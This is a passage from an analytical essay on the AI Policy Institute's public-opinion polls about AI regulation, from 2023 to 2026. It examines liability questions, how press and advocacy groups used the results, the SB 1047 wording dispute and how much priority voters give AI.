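Support for controls on virus research was about 15 points higher than support for controls on AI, even though the AI question was also about biological weapons. Unlike AI, viruses had recently killed millions of people. The testing rule would also have covered every AI model, however small, which made it much broader than anything in Biden's order. A rule limited to the most powerful models might have been more popular, or respondents might not have noticed the difference.

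Sports Illustrated had published AI-generated articles under the names and profiles of reporters who did not exist. In AIPI's poll, 84% called this unethical and 80% thought it should be illegal, but only 65% supported making companies disclose and watermark AI-generated content. Disclosure is the milder policy, so anyone who wants to outlaw hidden AI authorship should want disclosure too. The most likely explanation is that the Sports Illustrated questions described a scandal in which one company was clearly at fault, while the disclosure question described a general rule for all companies. The 65% is the better guide to how people would respond to a labeling law.

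### Who should be liable for harm

AIPI asked about liability in every survey from September to December except, as far as its releases show, those on the executive order and AI in war. Its questions changed each time, so comparing them can show what the answers depended on.

| Poll (2023) | Harm in question | Company liable | Opposing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2–6 | Harm from AI in general | 73% | 11% opposed |
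| October 25–26, California | Harm from AI in general | 63% | 14% opposed |
| November 29–30 | Nude images made without consent | 68% | Not in the release |
| November 29–30 | Creation of a new virus | 74% | Not in the release |
| November 29–30 | Racial discrimination in hiring | 75% | Not in the release |
| December 13 | Fake pornographic images made with Stability AI's model | 53% | 26%: only the people who made the images |

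AIPI summarized the November results in two contradictory ways. In the opening paragraph of its release, it wrote that most Americans would hold both the company that created an AI and the person who used it liable for a crime, but in the list of findings, it wrote that respondents thought "AI model developers, not end users" should be liable. The three percentages are shares of voters who would hold a company liable, so they are compatible with either summary. Unless respondents had to choose between the company and the user, the percentages don't show that voters wanted to exempt users from liability.

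The first version is more likely given the December question, in which AIPI contrasted holding Stability AI liable with the view that *only* the individuals who produced the images were responsible. Because of the word "only", people who chose company liability could still blame the individuals too. It would also be surprising if most voters wanted no penalty for someone who used AI to create a virus.

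AIPI's phrasing of the hiring result is also confusing. It reported that 75% would hold "the company" liable "if they use a model to racially discriminate against potential hires". Read literally, "the company" is an employer that uses AI to choose staff. If respondents understood it that way, the highest of the three figures measures support for holding a *user* liable, and for conduct that was already illegal.

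A commenter on *AI #42* argued more generally that many people say they want to hold large companies liable, but their support "tends to evaporate" once a proposal is specific enough to become law. He added that courts almost never hold the seller of a tool responsible when a customer deliberately misuses it. AIPI's results only partly support his argument. Naming a specific harm did not reduce support, which was 68% to 75% in November, close to the 73% for harm in general in September. But two weeks later, when AIPI named a company and let respondents blame only the users, 53% would hold the company liable for much the same kind of images, down from 68% in November. The margin of error on the difference between those two polls is about 5.7 points, so the 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

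Congress was arguing over the same issue at the time. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from that protection. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #41* that critics warned the bill defined generative AI so broadly that a company could be sued over text its spell checker had helped a user write. Mowshowitz thought courts would not go that far, but he also presumed that a software company should not be liable when someone intentionally uses its image editor to make a libelous fake, especially if the company had made a reasonable effort to watermark such images.

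The same post discusses an economic model that supports combining the two policies AIPI had polled on in California, mandatory testing and developer liability. In the model, when testing is cheap, the combination comes close to the best result for society, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause. Mowshowitz objected that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. One of these is that a trial period reveals all of a product's harms, which would not hold for an AI model whose dangers appear only after release.

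## How the polls were reported, used and disputed

AIPI wanted its polls to influence lawmakers, so it needed press coverage. It often gave a poll to one news outlet before publishing it. Axios received the first results in August 2023, Politico received the November 20–21 poll and at least two more in 2024, and TIME received one from late June 2024.

Press coverage of AIPI's polls seems to have depended more on exclusives than on topics. The polls on the executive order, OpenAI and the EU's AI Act covered some of the biggest AI news of the autumn but seem to have received little or no press coverage. The November 20–21 poll was not about a particular news event, yet Politico made it the lead item of its newsletter Digital Future Daily on November 29. A week later, Colson discussed AIPI's findings on a podcast, POLITICO's *What the public really thinks about AI* (2023), and argued that they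 should prompt regulators to act.

### Politico's report on AI in warfare

Robertson wrote that the November poll showed "overwhelming, bipartisan concern about the use of AI on the battlefield in particular". He reported that 58% of respondents supported an international agreement regulating AI in war, and 59% supported an agreement to ban AI from drone warfare and the nuclear chain of command. These clear majorities are hard to compare with the others in the article because Robertson gave some results as the share in favor and others as net support.

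If the usual 15% to 20% answered "don't know" and everyone else took a side, 58% support for the agreement on war means that 22% to 27% were opposed, for net support of roughly 31 to 36 points. Net support was 56 points for preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities and 60 points for preventing AI impersonations of people without their consent, so the agreement on war was probably less popular than either of these goals.

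The same conversion puts support for slowing the arrival of superhuman AI at about 70%. But only 41% supported an international treaty to ban AI smarter than humans. Colson told Robertson there was "a big difference" between elected officials and the public on superhuman AI. That may be true of slowing it, but a politician who proposed a ban would have had far less support.

Robertson also wrote that the more Americans learn about AI, "the more worried they are". His evidence was Colson's remark that awareness and skepticism had both risen in Pew's surveys over the years, which does not show that one caused the other. In April 2024, AIPI ran an experiment that bears on the question. It asked 1,039 people whether they worried that AI would soon be able to do their work, played them an AI-generated blues song, and asked again (POLITICO, 2024). The share who were very or somewhat worried rose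 from 31% to 45%, but the share who were not worried at all also rose, from 19% to 30%, leaving fewer people in between.

Readers did not always learn that AIPI had a stake in the results. Axios and Schreckinger had both mentioned its aims in 2023, but The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* described it as a think tank "aimed at measuring public opinion". Robertson's November article did not call it an advocacy group either, although Colson's quotes made his own views plain. In 2024 POLITICO called it "a pro-regulation AI think tank", and TIME said it advocated caution. That July, Robertson mistakenly called it the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute", a name that suggests a polling firm rather than an advocacy group.

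### Use in campaigns

AIPI and its allies used the polls to press for specific laws. In AIPI's release on the California poll, Encode Justice's founder, Sneha Revanur, said Californians knew that industry self-regulation "can no longer be the law of the land". Colson said the state legislature had a responsibility "to Californians, and to the world" to lead on AI policy.

Others referred to public opinion more generally. In December 2023, after Donald Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order, Zvi Mowshowitz urged his readers to publicize the promise because he expected the public to support the order.

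Campaign groups have continued to cite AIPI's later polls:

- In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released an AIPI poll on California's SB 1047. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) describes 59% support and 20% opposition as "broad and overwhelming".
- An April 2026 memo by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites an AIPI poll from January 2024, in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI.
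- The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used AIPI's June 2024 poll to argue that public support often comes years before legislation. Its examples were marijuana legalization, term limits and universal health insurance. The US still has neither term limits for Congress nor universal health insurance, so two of the three examples also show how long a popular idea can wait.

The June 2024 poll shows how a finding can change from one report to another. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. AIPI had described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so both options offered some advantage over rivals. Public Citizen, apparently citing the same poll, wrote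 that Americans "overwhelmingly reject" the idea that competition with China justifies leaving AI unregulated.

AIPI's research has also become harder to separate from lobbying. In January 2026, AIPI polled 2,830 likely voters in House districts. Its release, *New Polling* (2026), quoted Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, Colson's lobbying organization. Beall called the surveys "our polling" and said voters wanted AI legislation now.

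There is no sign that any lawmaker cited AIPI's late-2023 polls, although lawmakers do use polling on AI. According to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders cited 97% support for AI safety rules. That figure does not match any result AIPI announced in late 2023.

### AIPI's stake in the results

Before the autumn surveys began, AI Impacts warned in a footnote to *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) that AIPI is "a pro-caution advocacy organization" and that three other pollsters listed there may also have agendas.

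AIPI replies in part that an established pollster gets the same answers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the institute paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat a set of its questions, with the same wording and target population, and that the results "tracked closely", but it gives no figures for the comparison. Even an excellent match would show only that AIPI's panels were about as good as YouGov's, because a slanted question should skew both pollsters' results in the same way.

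Surveys with different questions are a better check, and AI Impacts collected several on the pace of AI development. When the pollster Public First offered a middle option, 33% of respondents wanted to slow AI down, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to speed it up. Slowing down had three times as much support as speeding up, but not a majority.

The same list probably explains why AIPI has published two versions of its best-known result. In its YouGov polling, 82% agreed that "we should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% preferred to speed up. On another question, 72% wanted to slow down development and deployment and 12% wanted to go faster. The 72% to 8% in AIPI's launch release therefore seems to combine the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. The 82% on AIPI's home page is a real result, not a copying error, but it is for a milder statement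 than the "slowing down" that the page describes, since a person can want to go deliberately without wanting to go slower than now.

### The wording dispute over SB 1047

The argument about wording became public in August 2024, as California's legislature prepared to vote on SB 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to make safety plans and allowed the state to sue developers whose models caused or threatened serious harm. AIPI had found 59% support for it in July and 65% in early August. Then the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, announced a poll of over 1,000 likely voters in which 28% supported it and 46% opposed it.

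The American Prospect obtained the Chamber's question. Respondents read that under the bill "small startup companies" could have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not follow "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules could drive companies and jobs out of California. But the bill covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill itself. Wiener said the question "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

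AIPI's question was fairer, but the sentence The American Prospect quoted from it mentions safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, but not cost. To settle the matter, AIPI wrote its next poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of AI regulation and opposed the bill. The blog Astral Codex Ten called this an "adversarial collaboration", meaning a study that opponents design together. AIPI and Ball surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14.

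| Poll (2024) | What respondents read | For the bill | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | A new agency, fines for small startups, companies leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | Safety tests, and liability for developers who did not take precautions | 70% | Not reported |
| AIPI and Ball, first question | The bill's main provisions and a short argument from each side | 62% | 25% |
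| AIPI and Ball, second question | More arguments from each side | 54% | 28% |
| AIPI and Ball, third question | Well-known supporters and opponents, with their arguments | 48% | 33% |

The Chamber's poll shows that hostile wording could turn a majority for the bill into a plurality against it. Ball's involvement had a much smaller effect. The 62% to 25% result on the jointly written question is close to AIPI's own results from July and early August, so those polls probably didn't inflate support by much. The 70% result from late August looks somewhat high.

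Support fell as respondents read more, with the margin shrinking from 37 points on the first question to 15 on the third. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* put the most favorable of the three results in its headline. Part of the drop may be due to a change in the question, from whether respondents supported a bill to which side they agreed with more.

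The results by party suggest another reason. Between the second and third questions, the share of Democrats who sided with the bill's supporters fell from 61% to 50%, while the share of Republicans barely changed (46% to 47%). The third question named two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed, among the opponents, and Elon Musk among the supporters. It also added new arguments, such as the burden on startups, so the names may not account for the whole drop. But voters in a real campaign hear from politicians they trust, and AIPI's 2023 questions rarely accounted for that.

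Wording also explains why two polls appear to conflict over who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI policy was best made at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Many voters seem to prefer federal rules but would rather have state rules than none. AIPI's national survey of June 2026 supports this reading, as 50% would let states regulate until Congress acts, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI.

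### A survey with a longer briefing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation informs respondents more thoroughly. For *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, released in March 2024, it took 3,610 registered voters through what it calls a "policymaking simulation". Respondents read a briefing on each proposal, judged strongly worded arguments for and against it, and only then gave their own view. The briefing covered AI's dangers and its benefits, including estimates that AI would add trillions of dollars to the world economy.

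The Program for Public Consultation still found large majorities in favor of regulation, with 74% supporting a new federal agency for AI and 77% supporting an international agency for large-scale AI projects. In AIPI's November 2023 poll, 51% had supported a "global watchdog" for AI.

This is the best evidence that AIPI did not get its majorities by hiding the other side's arguments. The figure was probably higher partly because people who might have told AIPI they did not know had formed a view by the end of the briefing. But the briefing also contained material that favored regulation. According to the Program for Public Consultation, it compared the proposed international agency to the one that oversees nuclear energy, and described calls for such an agency from the UN secretary-general and Sam Altman.

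### Eight framings in 2026

AIPI tested its own wording in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways:

| Question | Oversight | Alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
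| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) concluded that support for oversight persists however the question is framed. The evidence for this is good, but the range of 59% to 78% is not purely an effect of wording, because the questions cover different policies. Three of them cover nearly the same policy, a formal or required review before release, and their results are only three points apart, which supports AIPI's conclusion more strongly than the full range does.

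The 78% figure is the least informative of the eight. That question set standards that would prevent AI from being used to create biological weapons or from evading human control against no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal, and few people in Washington were defending the second option. The dispute at the time was over whether review should be voluntary or required, and support on that question was 65%.

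In two questions on data centers, support for an identically worded ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. The ban drew 57% support when the only other choice was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the other choice was a data center with guardrails. Reporting only the first result would have made voters look much more hostile to data centers than they were.

AIPI also wrote that partisan differences were "negligible" and that the widest gap was 11 points, on export controls. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported a 12-point gap, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supporting a formal review process. The newspaper's overall figure of 68% matches the result of the question that compared AI review with the review of new drugs, so it was probably describing the same survey. AIPI compared the parties using the other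 question on formal review, where the gap was two points. Majorities of both parties favored review on either question, but AIPI's claim about the size of the partisan gap depended on which question it used.

### Popularity and priorities

Mowshowitz, who wants strict limits on advanced AI, invoked public opinion in his December 2023 post but acknowledged there that majority support does not make a policy wise. He compared AI to genetically modified food, which many people believe, wrongly in his view, is unsafe to eat. He concluded that governments should give public opinion some weight but not automatically follow it, on AI or anything else.

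In its release on the OpenAI poll, the AI Policy Institute wrote that an active AI policy was right "on the merits" and also necessary to represent constituents. Polls are relevant only to the second argument, so the comparison affects only that one. Judging whether frontier models are dangerous enough to justify the rules requires other kinds of evidence.

Representation is also complicated because voters care about some issues far more than others. AIPI conceded that AI was not yet one of the issues they cared about most. AI Impacts, citing Gallup, reported that less than 1% of people considered AI the most important issue. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, about two weeks after AIPI and Ball found that a majority of likely voters supported it.

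The finding that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports AI regulation is weak evidence of how people would vote, because AIPI asked only about candidates' positions on AI. Real candidates also differ on party, taxes and abortion.

By the summer of 2026, AI was far more capable and more widely used, but it was still a low priority for most voters. The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. Its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, only slightly more than the 6% among all voters.

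One explanation is that many people who call extinction likely do not hold the belief very firmly. In 2023, AI Impacts found that answers about extinction varied greatly with how the question was framed, with a median estimate of the risk by 2100 of 1% in one survey and 15% in another. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thought the danger would remain theoretical to voters until it affected their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that such a change would take a crisis. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.
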